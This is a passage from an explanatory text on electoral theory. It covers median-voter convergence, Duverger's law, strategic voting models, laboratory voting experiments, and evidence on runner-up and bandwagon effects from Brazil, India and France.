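A ballot of three is still more likely than a ballot of two to include the Condorcet winner. If ten potential candidates have a strict majority ranking, the Condorcet winner is in a random pair 20% of the time and in a random group of three 30% of the time. But if an earlier round selects the three by first preferences, it can eliminate the Condorcet winner. In the four-candidate example where every voter ranks A second, A has no first preferences, so the other three would advance, and the majority preferences among them form a cycle.

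### When two parties compete for the median voter

One serious argument holds that limiting the choice of candidates matters little, because two parties that want only to win will both move to the median voter's position. The economist Anthony Downs made this argument famous in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), building on Harold Hotelling's 1929 analysis of where competing shops would locate. Suppose voters are evenly spread from 0 to 100 and the parties stand at 20 and 80, so that each expects half the vote. If the first party moves to 40, it wins with the votes of everyone below 60. The other party then moves inwards too, and the process stops only when both stand at 50, where a party that moves away from the median voter loses.

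On this view, plurality rule cuts the field to two parties, and competition then moves both to the median position. By Black's theorem, no other position can beat the median, so whichever party wins, voters get the Condorcet winner's policy without having to compare three candidates. A centrist who did not run would have offered them the same policy.

The argument rests on several assumptions. Voters' preferences must be single-peaked along one dimension. Lin and colleagues point out that with several dimensions there may be no stable pair of positions. The parties must know roughly where the median voter is, be free to move there, and care more about winning than about policy. Enough voters at the extremes must still vote for a party that has moved away from them, and no third party may threaten to enter.

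Primaries break the condition that parties can move freely. If the voters from 0 to 50 choose one nominee and those from 51 to 100 choose the other, the median voters of the two primaries sit at about 25 and 75. Nominees at those positions enter the general election 50 points apart. A centrist at 50 would beat either of them by 62.5 to 37.5 in a two-way race, but as a third candidate she would lose with only 25%. Nominees can move back towards the middle after the primary, but voters remember what they said during it.

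The threat of entry pulls parties apart in much the same way. In a 1984 model, the political scientist Thomas Palfrey let two established parties choose positions knowing that a third would then enter. With voters evenly spread, the two settle at 25 and 75 here too. If either moved towards the centre, the newcomer could take the voters that party left behind.

Activists and donors matter because they want particular policies as well as victory. Lin and colleagues model a party that picks its nominee to give its own supporters the most benefit on average, counting what they get if the other side wins. In an invented example, the party's first possible nominee is worth 60 to its supporters and 10 to everyone else, and the second is worth 50 and 40. The rival nominee is worth 20 to the party's supporters and 50 to everyone else. In one version of the model, a nominee's chance of winning is 50%,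 plus the nominee's total worth minus the rival's, divided by 200. The first nominee therefore has a 50% chance and the second has 60%. But the first gives the party's supporters 40 on average (half of 60 plus half of 20), and the second gives them only 38. A party that calculates perfectly therefore chooses the first, although the second is more likely to win and better for the electorate as a whole.

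Lin and colleagues don't regard this as a disaster. If each party's nominees always serve its own supporters better than the rival's nominees do, two of the three versions of their model always have a stable outcome, and the benefit lost compared with the best possible pair of nominees stays within a fixed bound. That is reassuring about total benefit, but it doesn't guarantee that a majority would prefer the winner to each alternative.

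Evidence from Congress goes against full convergence. David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler (2004) compared House districts that a Democrat had barely won with districts that a Republican had barely won. The two groups of voters were nearly alike, so by Downs's argument their representatives should have voted alike. Instead, their voting records differed about as much as those of the two parties generally did. The pull towards the median still exists, and the Texas result may be an example of it, since a party that picked its more extreme candidate lost a seat it had held for decades. But there the pull worked after the nomination, through the other party's victory.

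### Where more than two parties last

Duverger's law is a tendency with large exceptions. Its logic applies district by district, so the two leading parties can differ from one district to another. In India's 2024 election, the Bharatiya Janata Party won 36.6% of the vote and Congress 21.2%, leaving more than two fifths for others. The Samajwadi Party won 37 seats in Uttar Pradesh and the Trinamool Congress 29 in West Bengal. Many districts nevertheless had only two serious contenders, partly because allied parties had divided the seats among themselves before the vote. The Bloc Québécois also survives on regional support, in Quebec.

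In Canada, the tendency toward two parties has also varied in strength. The two largest parties together took about two thirds of the vote in 2021 and 85% in 2025, under the same electoral system.

In Britain, by contrast, the vote has become more divided among parties. Labour and the Conservatives shared only 57% of the vote in 2024. In South West Norfolk, Labour won with 26.7%, ahead of the former prime minister Liz Truss on 25.3% and Reform on 22.5%. Because the three candidates were so close and nearly three quarters of voters chose someone other than the winner, it is almost impossible to tell from the count who would have won the pairwise comparisons. By the end of 2025, Reform led the national polls with a little under 30%, and four other parties each had between about 12% and 20%.

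National figures like these can hide local two-candidate races. In October 2025, voters in Caerphilly, in south Wales, filled a vacant seat in the Welsh parliament by plurality. Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, won with 47%, Reform came second with 36%, and Labour, which had held the seat since the parliament opened in 1999, fell to 11%. All the main parties had put up candidates, so the voters themselves narrowed the contest to two.

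## Why voters abandon candidates they prefer

In Caerphilly every main party was on the ballot, yet more than four voters in five chose Plaid Cymru or Reform. Some former Labour voters had presumably come to prefer another party. Others may have still preferred Labour but voted for Plaid Cymru because it looked like the only party able to beat Reform. Duverger described this sort of strategic voting as the psychological effect of plurality rule. Electors "soon realize that their votes are wasted" on a third party and move to the less evil of its two rivals. Palfrey's *A Mathematical Proof of Duverger's Law* treats this effect solely as rational strategic voting.

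### When a single ballot matters

One ballot can change the winner only if the other ballots leave the leading candidates tied or one vote apart. A voter who cares only about who wins should therefore weigh each possible tie or near-tie by how likely it is and how much she would gain from changing the result.

Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, put this into a formula. Under plurality rule, the value to a voter of voting for candidate i is

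G(i) = Σ pᵢⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ)

where the sum runs over every rival j, and

- uᵢ is the value that the voter places on a victory for i, and uⱼ the value she places on a victory for j;
- pᵢⱼ is how likely she thinks a near-tie for first place between i and j is.

Each term in G(i) represents a possible near-tie between candidate i and another candidate j. The term is positive if the voter prefers i and negative if she prefers j. Under plurality voting, she votes for the candidate with the highest G. More generally, if a ballot gives vᵢ points to candidate i, she chooses the points that maximize the sum of vᵢ × G(i). Under approval voting, for example, she votes for every candidate whose G is positive.

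Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996) set out the formula's three assumptions in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*. First, voters can ignore near-ties among all three candidates because they are much rarer than near-ties between two. Second, the chance that a ballot lifts one candidate past another is proportional to the difference in points it gives them. Third, voters' only motive is to get the best expected result.

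In the 100-voter election, 13 voters rank the candidates Centre, Left, Right. Suppose one of them values a Centre victory at 10, a Left victory at 6 and a Right victory at 0. A poll puts Left on 40, Right on 35 and Centre on 25, and she thinks a near-tie between Left and Right is ten times as likely as a near-tie between Centre and either of them. If each of the rarer near-ties has a weight of 1, a vote for Centre is worth (10 − 6) + (10 − 0) = 14, a vote for Left is worth 10 × (6 − 0) + (6 − 10) = 56, and a vote for Right is worth −70, so she votes for Left.

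She would vote for Left instead of her favourite whenever a near-tie between Left and Right was more than three times as likely as each of the other two near-ties. If she valued a Left victory at only 2, it would have to be more than 13 times as likely. How readily a voter deserts her favourite depends on how much she likes her second choice as well as on the polls. A pairwise comparison uses only her ranking of the candidates, which is not enough to determine how she will vote.

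Only the ratios between these probabilities affect her choice. In a large electorate they are all tiny, which makes it puzzling that she votes at all, but scaling them all by the same factor does not change which G is highest.

If each of 1,000 voters independently chose Left with probability 40%, Right with 35% and Centre with 25%, a tie for first place between Left and Right would be more than a million times as likely as a tie involving Centre. At those odds, almost nobody would keep voting for Centre. Real voters are also unsure how much support each candidate has, because a poll can be wrong about the electorate as a whole. This makes an unexpectedly strong result for the third candidate much more plausible. Myatt and Fisher (2002) criticise theories that predict complete desertion for leaving out this uncertainty.

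Another objection is that voters do not make these calculations. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014), in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, note that people are bad at estimating probabilities, and that Myerson and Weber do not explain how voters would reach an equilibrium. In their own model, a voter takes a poll as roughly right and treats every result close to it as possible, without estimating probabilities. She leaves her candidate only if another vote would serve her at least as well in all of those results and better in some. In simulations on both invented and real rankings, voters who start by voting sincerely and then follow this rule quickly reach an equilibrium, usually with two main candidates. So the argument for desertion requires only that voters have a fair idea of who is out of the running.

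### Self-fulfilling results

Myerson and Weber call a result a voting equilibrium if it justifies the beliefs that led people to vote as they did. They proved that one always exists. Plurality rule often has several, because voters act on their beliefs about who is viable and so make them come true.

After the poll of 40, 35 and 25, Centre's voters conclude that the race is between Left and Right and move to their second choices, so Left wins by 53 to 47. Their belief that Centre could not win turns out to be correct. Left is the pairwise winner on the ballots cast, although Centre is still the pairwise winner under the voters' actual preferences.

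Now suppose that the same 100 people had seen a poll that wrongly put Centre second, with Left at 40, Centre at 35 and Right at 25. The pollster may have drawn a bad sample, or people may have been going by the last election, when Centre did better. Right's 35 supporters now think their candidate is out of the race. They all prefer Centre to Left, so they switch, and Centre wins by 60 to 40. This result is as stable as the other one. A Right supporter who switched back would only help Left, and because Right gets no votes in the official count, it appears never to have been in contention.

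| Candidates whom voters see as viable | Who switches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left and Right | Centre's 25 supporters | Left 53, Right 47 |
| Left and Centre | Right's 35 supporters | Centre 60, Left 40 |
| Centre and Right | Left's 40 supporters | Centre 65, Right 35 |

Only an unusual poll would lead voters to the expectations in the last row, since Left has the most first preferences, but once they believed it they would have no reason to change their votes. The preferences are the same in every row, but Centre, the Condorcet winner, wins whenever voters consider her one of the two viable candidates and gets no votes when they don't.

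Right wins in none of the rows because a Condorcet loser loses every two-candidate race. In Miller's British example, the 20 Liberals can keep out Labour, the Condorcet loser, by switching to the Conservative. But the Conservative then wins the seat, although voters would choose the Liberal over the Conservative by 66 to 34. In simulations by Meir and colleagues, strategic voting also generally produced a better winner than truthful voting.

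Strategic voting is more reliable at keeping out the worst candidate than at electing the best one. A Condorcet winner whom many voters rank second and few rank first starts out third in the polls and is the first to lose her supporters.

### From one poll to the next

The theory so far does not explain how voters reach an equilibrium. *Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) models a fixed electorate through a series of polls, each giving the exact number of votes for every candidate. After each poll, a voter assumes that each of the other ballots will almost certainly stay where it is but has a tiny chance of slipping to another candidate. She then chooses the ballot that serves her best in the most likely cases where her vote would affect the result, which are the cases that need the fewest slips. All the voters revise their ballots at the same time, and another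 poll follows.

If the poll shows 40 votes for Left, 35 for Right and 25 for Centre, a Centre voter who leaves out her own ballot counts 40, 35 and 24. If three Left ballots slipped to Right, Left would have 37 and Right 38, and her vote for Left would make a tie. Her vote for Centre could matter only if at least nine ballots slipped to Centre. When each slip is very unlikely, nine slips are far less likely than three, so she votes for whichever of Left and Right she prefers.

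Weigel and colleagues prove that this reasoning settles most contests after one revision. If everyone starts by voting sincerely and the runner-up in the poll is at least four votes ahead of every lower candidate, each voter then votes for whichever of the top two she prefers, and nobody wants to move again. The result is the same as a sincere run-off between the top two, without a formal elimination. The threshold is four because each voter leaves out her own ballot, which can shrink a lead by one. With a lead of at least three, the smallest number of slips that could tie the top two is too small to let a lower candidate catch up. With three candidates, and slips equally likely in all directions, a lead of two votes is enough.

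In the 100-voter election, the runner-up leads the third candidate by ten votes, so after voters revise their votes once, the totals are 53, 47 and 0. If voters' preferences are random draws from a fixed distribution, the chance that a contest does not settle immediately falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of voters, so an electorate four times as large has at most about half the risk.

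Voters switch candidates in a less orderly way when there are near-ties. In one of the paper's examples, four voters rank the candidates A, B, C. Three rank them B, A, C but like A nearly as much as B, and two rank them C, B, A but like B nearly as much as C. The sincere count is 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. C's voters switch to B. At the same time, B's voters switch to A, because each of them sees B and C tied at 2 when they leave out their own ballot. The count is now 7, 2, 0. Since C has no votes left, B's original voters return to B, who wins by 5 to 4. B is the Condorcet winner, but would have lost if everyone had voted sincerely.

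Sometimes voters never stop revising their votes. Suppose two voters rank the candidates A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, one ranks them C, A, B, and one ranks them C, B, A. If everyone votes sincerely, each candidate gets two votes. A's and B's supporters then switch to C, while C's supporters switch to their second choices, so C gets four votes and A and B get one each. In the next round everybody votes for C, and in the round after that A's and B's supporters return to their favourites, which restores the tie. For suitable strengths of preference this cycle repeats forever, even though C beats each rival 4 to 2 head-to-head. Weigel and colleagues also construct an election with 27 voters in which the poll repeats every five rounds but the ballots repeat only every ten, and they prove that larger electorates allow cycles of any length.

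These cycles are mostly a theoretical curiosity, because they require a near-tie and a whole electorate reacting to the same exact count at the same time. When voters change their votes one at a time, plurality contests reach a stable outcome, given a suitable rule for ties. The quick convergence also calls for some caution, because in a constituency with 50,000 voters nobody can know that a candidate is four votes ahead, and small parties do not lose all their support after one poll.

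The theory also allows a result that looks stable with three serious candidates. Suppose 30 voters favour A, 30 favour B and 40 favour C, and the supporters of A and B all rank C last. If A and B are exactly level, neither group has a reason to switch to the other's candidate, and C wins although 60 voters like C least. Fey (1997) showed in *Stability and Coordination in Duverger's Law* that such results are unstable once voters respond to polls. If a poll puts A on 31 and B on 29, a few of B's supporters move to A. The next poll shows a wider gap, more of them move, and this continues until A faces C alone and wins. If the first poll had put B on 31 and A on 29, B would have won.

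### Elections in the laboratory

Researchers rarely know what real voters want, so they cannot easily tell a strategic vote from a sincere one. Forsythe and colleagues avoided this problem by running elections among students at the University of Iowa and paying them according to who won. Each group had 14 voters. Four earned $1.60 if Orange won, $1.20 if Green won and 30 cents if Blue won. Another four had the Orange and Green payments swapped. The remaining six earned $1.90 if Blue won and 60 cents otherwise. Everyone knew these figures. Blue is the Condorcet loser because it would lose to either rival by 8 to 6, but if everyone votes sincerely, Blue wins with six votes to four each for Orange and Green.

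Each group held eight elections in a row with the same candidates. Under plurality rule, six groups voted without polls and six took a non-binding poll before each election. Blue would have won every election if everyone had voted sincerely. Counting ties as fractions of a win, Blue won 26% of the elections without polls and 20% of those with polls. The third-place candidate got only 10% of the vote on average.

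The polls mattered because they showed the majority which of its two candidates to support. In 44 of the 48 elections with polls, either Orange or Green was ahead of the other in the poll, and in 41 of those the one ahead won or tied for first. In the other four, Orange and Green were tied in the poll. Blue won three of those elections and tied for first in the fourth. In one group without polls, two Orange supporters refused to join the rest of the majority, and Green tied with Blue in each of the last six elections.

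| Voting rule | Blue's wins without polls | Blue's wins with polls |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26% | 20% |
| Approval voting | 19% | 15% |
| Borda's method | 10% | 11% |

With only one session per cell of this table, the differences between the rules are only marginally significant, and the 1996 sessions alone are not enough to show that polls helped. *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993), an earlier study by the same team, found that Blue won significantly less often when voters had polls. It also found that the majority usually settled on whichever of its two candidates came first on the poll and the ballot paper, and that groups with a shared history used earlier results to choose between the two.

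The order of names on a ballot does not indicate which candidate is better. That did no harm in these electorates, because four voters preferred Orange to Green, four preferred Green to Orange and six were indifferent, so neither was the pairwise winner. The experiments therefore show that voters can learn to avoid a Condorcet loser, but not that they find a Condorcet winner when there is one.

*Divided Majority and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer, 2015; journal version 2016) studies a majority whose members have only partial information about which of their two candidates is better, while a minority supports a third. Under plurality rule, if majority voters follow their own information, the count reveals which candidate more of them think is better, but the split may let the minority win. If they all back one candidate, they beat the minority but may have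 picked the worse one. In the laboratory, groups did both. Approval voting removes this dilemma because majority voters can support both of their candidates, and it produced substantially better results for the voters.

Whether voters coordinate also depends on what they know about one another's preferences. In an experiment reported in *Multicandidate elections*, Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2017) varied whether voters knew how preferences were divided across the electorate. Voters who knew overwhelmingly backed one candidate, who won almost every time, while most of those who didn't know voted sincerely. Real electorates fall somewhere between these cases, because polls are informative but imperfect.

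One laboratory result fits the pivotal-voter account badly. *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, 2019) compared plurality rule with a system that holds a second round if nobody wins a majority in the first. A second round gives a divided majority another chance to unite, so its members should have less reason to abandon their favourites in the first round. But they abandoned them about as often under both rules, even where sincere voting was an equilibrium only under the two-round system. Bouton and colleagues conclude that the apparent wish to coordinate is to some extent irrational.

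### The runner-up effect

Outside the laboratory, voters can use a previous election as they would a poll. If supporters of the losing candidates want to unite next time, the runner-up is the obvious choice. But runners-up also tend to be better known and better funded than third-placed candidates, and they had more votes to begin with, so simply comparing their later careers would show little about the effect of finishing second.

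Anagol and Fujiwara (2014), in *The Runner-Up Effect*, measured the effect of finishing second rather than third with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. Here the cut-off is zero on the gap between a candidate's vote share and that of her rival for second place. She came second if the gap is slightly above zero and third if it is slightly below. A candidate's talent, money and popularity should change only gradually as the gap crosses zero, because a difference of a few votes is close to luck, but her rank changes all at once. Any jump at zero in her chance of winning the next election is therefore the effect of rank. The method would fail if candidates could control their totals finely enough to choose their side of the cut-off, which is hard to do in an ordinary election.

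The jump was large even though the two candidates had nearly equal support, neither won office, and the rules gave the runner-up no advantage at the next election.

| Next election | Barely third | Barely second |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian mayors: ran again | 30.3% | 39.7% |
| Brazilian mayors: won | 9.5% | 17.8% |
| Indian state assemblies: ran again | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| Indian state assemblies: won | 7.8% | 11.2% |

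Candidates who did not run again count as not having won. Since runners-up ran again more often, Anagol and Fujiwara also calculated how large the effect on winning must be among those who ran. Even the lowest estimate was well above zero, except in Canada. The Canadian and Indian federal elections showed effects in the same direction, but there were fewer of these elections and the estimates depended more on the method's details.

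Anagol and Fujiwara think that coordination explains more of the runner-up effect than parties, donors and journalists treating second place as a sign of merit. Their best evidence comes from more than 8,000 Brazilian polling stations in 144 elections where second and third place were close. Stations that had favoured the third-placed candidate gave more of their votes to the runner-up in the next election than stations that had favoured the winner or the minor candidates. The effect was also stronger where the second and third candidates had many votes relative to the winner and came from parties with similar platforms, which is where a majority is most likely to be divided. Coming third instead of fourth made no difference, and Canadian newspapers covered the close second and third candidates about equally. The data cannot show who coordinated, and it may have been party leaders and donors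 as much as voters.

They also suggest reading the effect as a measure of failed coordination. If voters' preferences stay the same and strategic voting accounts for the whole effect, a gain of x percentage points means that in x% of these elections the winner would have lost a two-way race against the runner-up, a mistake the next election corrects. By this reading, plurality rule elected someone who was not the pairwise winner in at least 8.3% of close elections in Brazil and 3.4% in India.

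Anagol and Fujiwara acknowledge that preferences change between elections and that other factors may contribute, so the figures could be too high. They could also be too low, because six in ten Brazilian candidates who barely finished second did not run again, and voters cannot unite behind someone who is not on the ballot. The figures apply only to elections with a close contest for second place, where coordination is hardest.

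Khalil, Oak and Ponnusamy (2024), in *The heterogeneous role of party affiliation in the runner‐up effect*, found that only runners-up without a major party's backing were significantly more likely than third-placed candidates to run again or to win at the next election. They infer that voters and parties also treat a major party's backing as a sign of a candidate's quality. If so, second place matters most for candidates whose quality voters could not otherwise judge, such as the independents who make up about a fifth of the second- and third-placed candidates in Indian state elections. It would be risky to apply the Brazilian figure to countries like Britain, where nearly every serious candidate has a well-known party label.

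### How many voters switch

Estimates of strategic voting differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, distinguish voters who would desert a hopeless favourite from those who actually do. From Japanese general-election results, they estimate that 63.4% to 84.9% of voters are strategic. Only 1.4% to 4.2% of these strategic voters voted for someone other than their favourite, which the paper calls misaligned voting.

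The two figures are compatible, because most strategic voters have no reason to switch. If all 100 voters in the example are strategic, the 75 who favour Left or Right still vote for their favourite after the poll, and only Centre's 25 supporters switch. If Centre had only three supporters, only three votes would be misaligned, even though all 100 voters were strategic. A low count of misaligned votes may therefore mean that people vote sincerely, that most of them already support a viable candidate, or that parties removed the hopeless candidates before anyone voted.

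A better test is to look only at people who would gain from switching. Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, did this with British Election Study data from the 2005, 2010 and 2015 general elections. They used each respondent's ratings of the parties to measure how much she would value each result, and a model of possible election outcomes to estimate the effect of her vote. They then took the expected benefit of her best vote for another party and subtracted the expected benefit of voting for her favourite. If the difference is positive, she should switch.

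About half of voters cast the correct strategic vote when the incentive to do so was largest. Older voters responded more to this incentive than younger ones, and higher-income voters more than lower-income ones, while education made little difference. Eggers and Vivyan note that these age and income gaps are smaller than those in turnout but add to them.

It is less clear why the other half still vote for their favourite. Some may misjudge the race. Others may value a vote for their favourite for its own sake, which the economist Jörg Spenkuch calls a "sincerity bias", or may want to build up a party for future elections. In Eggers and Vivyan's model, a voter switches only when the gain from switching exceeds the value she places on a sincere vote plus any error in her view of the race. Someone strongly attached to a small party would vote for it almost regardless of its chances.

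### Vote splitting

When about half of a hopeless candidate's supporters stay with that candidate, a majority can divide its votes between two candidates and lose to a third, which political scientists call vote splitting. In the 100-voter election with the mistaken poll, Centre starts with 25 votes and needs at least 16 of Right's 35 supporters to overtake Left. If 17 switch, Centre wins by 42 to 40. If only 14 switch, Left wins by 40 to 39, although the 21 people who still vote for Right all prefer Centre to Left. Preferences and the poll are the same in both cases, and only three voters' willingness to compromise differs.

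*Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2018) estimates the effect of a third candidate in the second round of French elections. In parliamentary and many local elections, the top two candidates advance to the second round, and a third joins them only with the votes of more than 12.5% of registered voters. The candidate with the most votes in that round wins. The study uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing districts where the third candidate just qualified with districts where the third candidate just missed. The third candidate's presence brought out some extra voters, but it also took votes from the top two, mainly from the one who was politically closer, and caused that candidate's defeat in one fifth of the races. Voters knew from the official first-round results who was third, so poor information is unlikely to be the main reason they voted for the third candidate.

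Some well-known American elections may fit the same pattern. Forsythe and colleagues cite the 1912 presidential election, when Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft, a former and a sitting Republican president, split a majority of the popular vote and Woodrow Wilson won. They also cite the 1970 Senate race in New York, in which a Democrat and a liberal Republican divided the liberal vote and a Conservative won with about two fifths of the total. Wilson might have won a two-way race in 1912, though, because some of Roosevelt's progressive supporters may have preferred him to Taft, and the ballots do not record their second choices. Eggers and Vivyan claim more cautiously that the 2000 and 2016 presidential results might have been different if voters on the left had voted more strategically or voters on the right less so.

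Vote splitting is hardest to avoid when second and third place are close, because voters who are willing to compromise do not know which candidate to compromise on. The Iowa groups had this problem after their tied polls. Many voters in South West Norfolk probably had it too in 2024, when Labour finished first and Reform third, only 4.2 points apart. A resident who wanted above all to defeat Labour could not easily have told whether to support Truss or the Reform candidate.

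## How being ahead changes votes and opinions

A Reform supporter in South West Norfolk who voted for Truss to keep Labour out changed her vote, but she still liked Reform best. People also move towards a leading candidate for reasons unrelated to wasted votes. Nobody can tell from the vote count which reason someone had, because each vote adds one to the leader's total whatever the reason.

In the 100-voter election, 13 voters rank the candidates Centre, Left, Right. Suppose one of them reads that Left is ahead in the polls and votes for Left. She may be voting strategically to keep Right out, or she may enjoy backing the winner. In either case she still ranks Centre first, and only the ballot profile has changed. But the news may also have improved her opinion of Left, perhaps because she thinks so many people are unlikely to be wrong. Then her ranking has changed, and if enough voters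 changed their rankings in this way, Left could replace Centre as the Condorcet winner.

Taking Centre off the ballot would separate some of these motives. With only Left and Right standing, a strategic voter gains nothing by voting against the candidate she prefers. Voters who like backing winners would still vote for the leader, as would voters persuaded by the leader's popularity. Researchers can distinguish these two groups only by asking voters what they think as well as counting their ballots.

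The bandwagon effect is the support a candidate gains from being seen as ahead, apart from strategic voting, and the underdog effect is support gained from being seen as behind. News that a race is over can also change the result by keeping people from voting, even if nobody switches candidates.

### Near-ties in French elections

The most extensive evidence comes from France. In *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects* (2019, published in a journal in 2023), Granzier, Pons and Tricaud analysed 22,557 races in 14 parliamentary and 12 local elections between 1958 and 2017. A candidate wins in the first round only with more than half of the votes and the support of more than a quarter of registered voters. Otherwise the top two candidates, and sometimes a third or fourth, qualify for a second round a week later. Any of them may withdraw.

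Granzier, Pons and Tricaud, like Anagol and Fujiwara, compared candidates who finished almost level. First and second were within two percentage points of each other in 2,581 races, second and third in 1,874, and third and fourth in 758. The French setting has two advantages over a comparison between separate elections. The week between rounds is too short for the higher-ranked candidate to become much better known. The candidate who comes first in the first round has not yet won the election, so the benefits of holding office cannot explain how she does in the second.

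The table gives the estimates for two candidates whose first-round votes were practically equal.

| Near-tie in the first round | Ran in the second round: lower-ranked | Higher-ranked | Won the seat: lower-ranked | Higher-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 94.1% | 99.7% | 45.8% | 51.6% |
| Second and third | 57.2% | 80.7% | 4.8% | 14.7% |
| Third and fourth | 30.0% | 44.6% | 0.5% | 2.7% |

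Coming second instead of third tripled a candidate's chance of winning the seat, and coming first instead of second raised it by 5.8 percentage points. The gain from coming third instead of fourth was smaller and is statistically less certain.

Much of this is the coordination that Duverger's law predicts. When the top two came from the same political camp, such as the left, finishing first raised a candidate's chance of staying in the race by 35.2 percentage points and of winning by 30.5. When they came from different camps, both effects were close to zero. In races with at least three qualifiers, finishing first raised the chance of winning by 5.3 points. The gain was 9.9 points if the third candidate was less than five points behind the second, and 15 points if the gap was under 2.5. The top two and their supporters had more to gain by uniting when the third candidate was closer.

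Some of the gain comes from withdrawals and some from voters. Comparing only the candidates who ran would not separate the two reliably, because runners-up who stay in may be stronger than those who withdraw. Granzier and colleagues therefore calculated the highest and lowest gains that voters could have produced. An estimated 5.6% of candidates would run if they came first but withdraw if they came second. If none of these candidates could have won from second place, withdrawing lost them no wins, and voters produced the whole gain. If they would have won as often as the narrow leaders who ran (51.8% of the time), withdrawals account for 0.518 × 5.6, or 2.9 points, leaving 2.9 for voters.

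Voters' response to first place raised a candidate's chance of winning by between 2.9 and 5.9 points, though the lower figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their response to second place over third raised it by between 6.9 and 12.2 points, and both figures are statistically significant. But voters who abandon the third candidate may just be avoiding a wasted vote, so this result is weak evidence of whether people like to back the leader.

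### When only two candidates are left

Coming first helps a candidate even when the third candidate failed to qualify for the second round. Candidates who had barely come first won 53% of these races and candidates who had barely come second won 47.1%. Strategy cannot explain this gap of 5.9 points, because voters had nobody to unite against.

Suppose A and B each got about 30% in the first round, as is typical in close races, and A came first by a dozen votes. The 40% who chose somebody else now have to pick between A and B, and some people who stayed at home will turn out. A dozen votes contain almost no information about which of the two these people prefer. If preferences alone decided the second round, narrow leaders and narrow runners-up would win equally often. The gap in how often they actually win implies that in about six such districts out of 100, the other candidate would have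 won if those few first-round votes had gone the other way.

The winner of that second round is the Condorcet winner of the pair, by the definition given earlier. In those six districts, which candidate was the Condorcet winner therefore depended on the order in which the candidates had finished a week before. May's theorem shows that majority rule treats votes fairly once people have decided how to cast them, but it does not cover what influenced those decisions.

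| Races with only two qualifiers | All | Same camp | Different camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from first place in the chance of running | 1.8 points | 18.6 points | none |
| Gain from first place in the chance of winning | 5.9 points | 16.4 points | 4.9 points |
| Runners-up who ran: average vote share | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| Runners-up who ran: share who won | 48.0% | 52.6% | 47.6% |

Withdrawals are part of the explanation even here. When both candidates came from the same camp, the runner-up withdrew in 18.6% of the near-ties, so the other won unopposed and voters never chose between the two head-to-head. This happened mostly on the left, where allied parties have agreed that the runner-up will withdraw. They argue that their own supporters' first-round choice should decide between the two, and that a second round would let supporters of defeated candidates choose between two left-wingers.

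When the top two candidates came from different camps and nearly tied in the first round, no runner-up withdrew, yet finishing first still raised the chance of winning by 4.9 percentage points. Granzier and colleagues attribute this to people who want to vote for the winner. Such voters need not be naive, because if enough of them expect the first-round leader to win, their votes make her more likely to win and the expectation becomes correct. This resembles Myerson and Weber's voting equilibria, except that voters here have no third candidate to keep out.

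It is much less clear how many voters behave this way. Granzier and colleagues estimate that coming first adds between 1.0 and 1.9 points to a candidate's vote in these races. That gain seems to come almost entirely from races in which the runner-up withdrew and the leader took 100% of the vote. Where runners-up stayed in, they averaged 50.0% of the second-round vote, so the leaders, their only opponents, also averaged 50.0%. The same applies to candidates from the same camp, for whom the estimated gain is 7.5 to 18.6 points. When both of them stayed in, the runner-up won slightly more than half the time.

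For candidates from different camps, where withdrawals play no part, finishing first added only 0.2 points to a candidate's vote share, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is hard to reconcile with a 4.9-point gain in the chance of winning. An extra 0.2 points changes the result only when the runner-up would otherwise have finished within 0.2 points of half the vote. For 4.9% of races to be that close, about a quarter of all runners-up would have to finish between 49% and 50%, which is unlikely. Chance may have exaggerated the 4.9-point gain, since a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if rank had no effect.

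The French figures are therefore good evidence that rank affects who wins the seat, through withdrawals and through coordination against third candidates, but weaker evidence that voters choosing between two candidates prefer whoever is ahead.

### Nineteen other countries

The evidence from abroad is better on this point. Granzier and colleagues collected 4,075 races from 72 parliamentary elections held between 1850 and 2018 in 19 other countries that have used two rounds, including Poland, Norway, Haiti, Mali and New Zealand. Coming first instead of second in the first round raised a candidate's chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. Coming second instead of third raised it by 15.8 points, though this estimate is imprecise because few of these races had more than two qualifiers.

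Where only two candidates qualified, finishing first raised the chance of winning by 7.3 percentage points, from a base of 46.2%. A gap this large would be very unlikely if rank had no effect. Withdrawals cannot explain much of it, since finishing first raised the chance of running by only 0.8 points. Five of the seven countries with enough races to examine separately showed large positive effects, which were statistically significant in the Czech Republic, Norway and Poland.

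These data also have limitations. About a third of the candidates belonged to parties that could not be placed on a left-right scale, so it is unclear whether the effect held between opponents from different camps. The second round also came later, usually after two weeks, which gave parties and newspapers more time to react to the first result.

Granzier and colleagues checked whether something other than voters' choices might explain the gain from rank in France. They first tested whether the narrow leaders were a different sort of candidate, comparing gender, party, earlier candidacies and other traits in 54 tests. Only one test showed a clear difference, which is about what chance would produce. The leaders also spent no more on their campaigns in the elections since 1992, although the spending records cover the whole campaign, not the final week alone.

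A search of 76,679 newspaper articles published between the two rounds of elections since 1997 found no difference in how often they mentioned the leaders and their rivals. In 517 articles about very close races, journalists wrote no more favourably about the leaders. Lower-placed candidates also did not withdraw more often when the candidate politically closest to them had come first.

Voters might also treat first place as a sign of quality, in which case their opinions really would have changed. Granzier, Pons and Tricaud think this explains little. A lead of a few votes is not evidence of quality, and about 80% of the articles that reported first-round results also gave the vote shares or described how close the race was. If voters were learning from rank, the effect should also be smaller for politicians they already know, but it was just as large for incumbents and for people who had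 stood before. They acknowledge that these tests are indirect. Many people read only the headline, and a reader who knows only that A came first could reasonably take it as a point in A's favour.

### Experiments and elections that disagree

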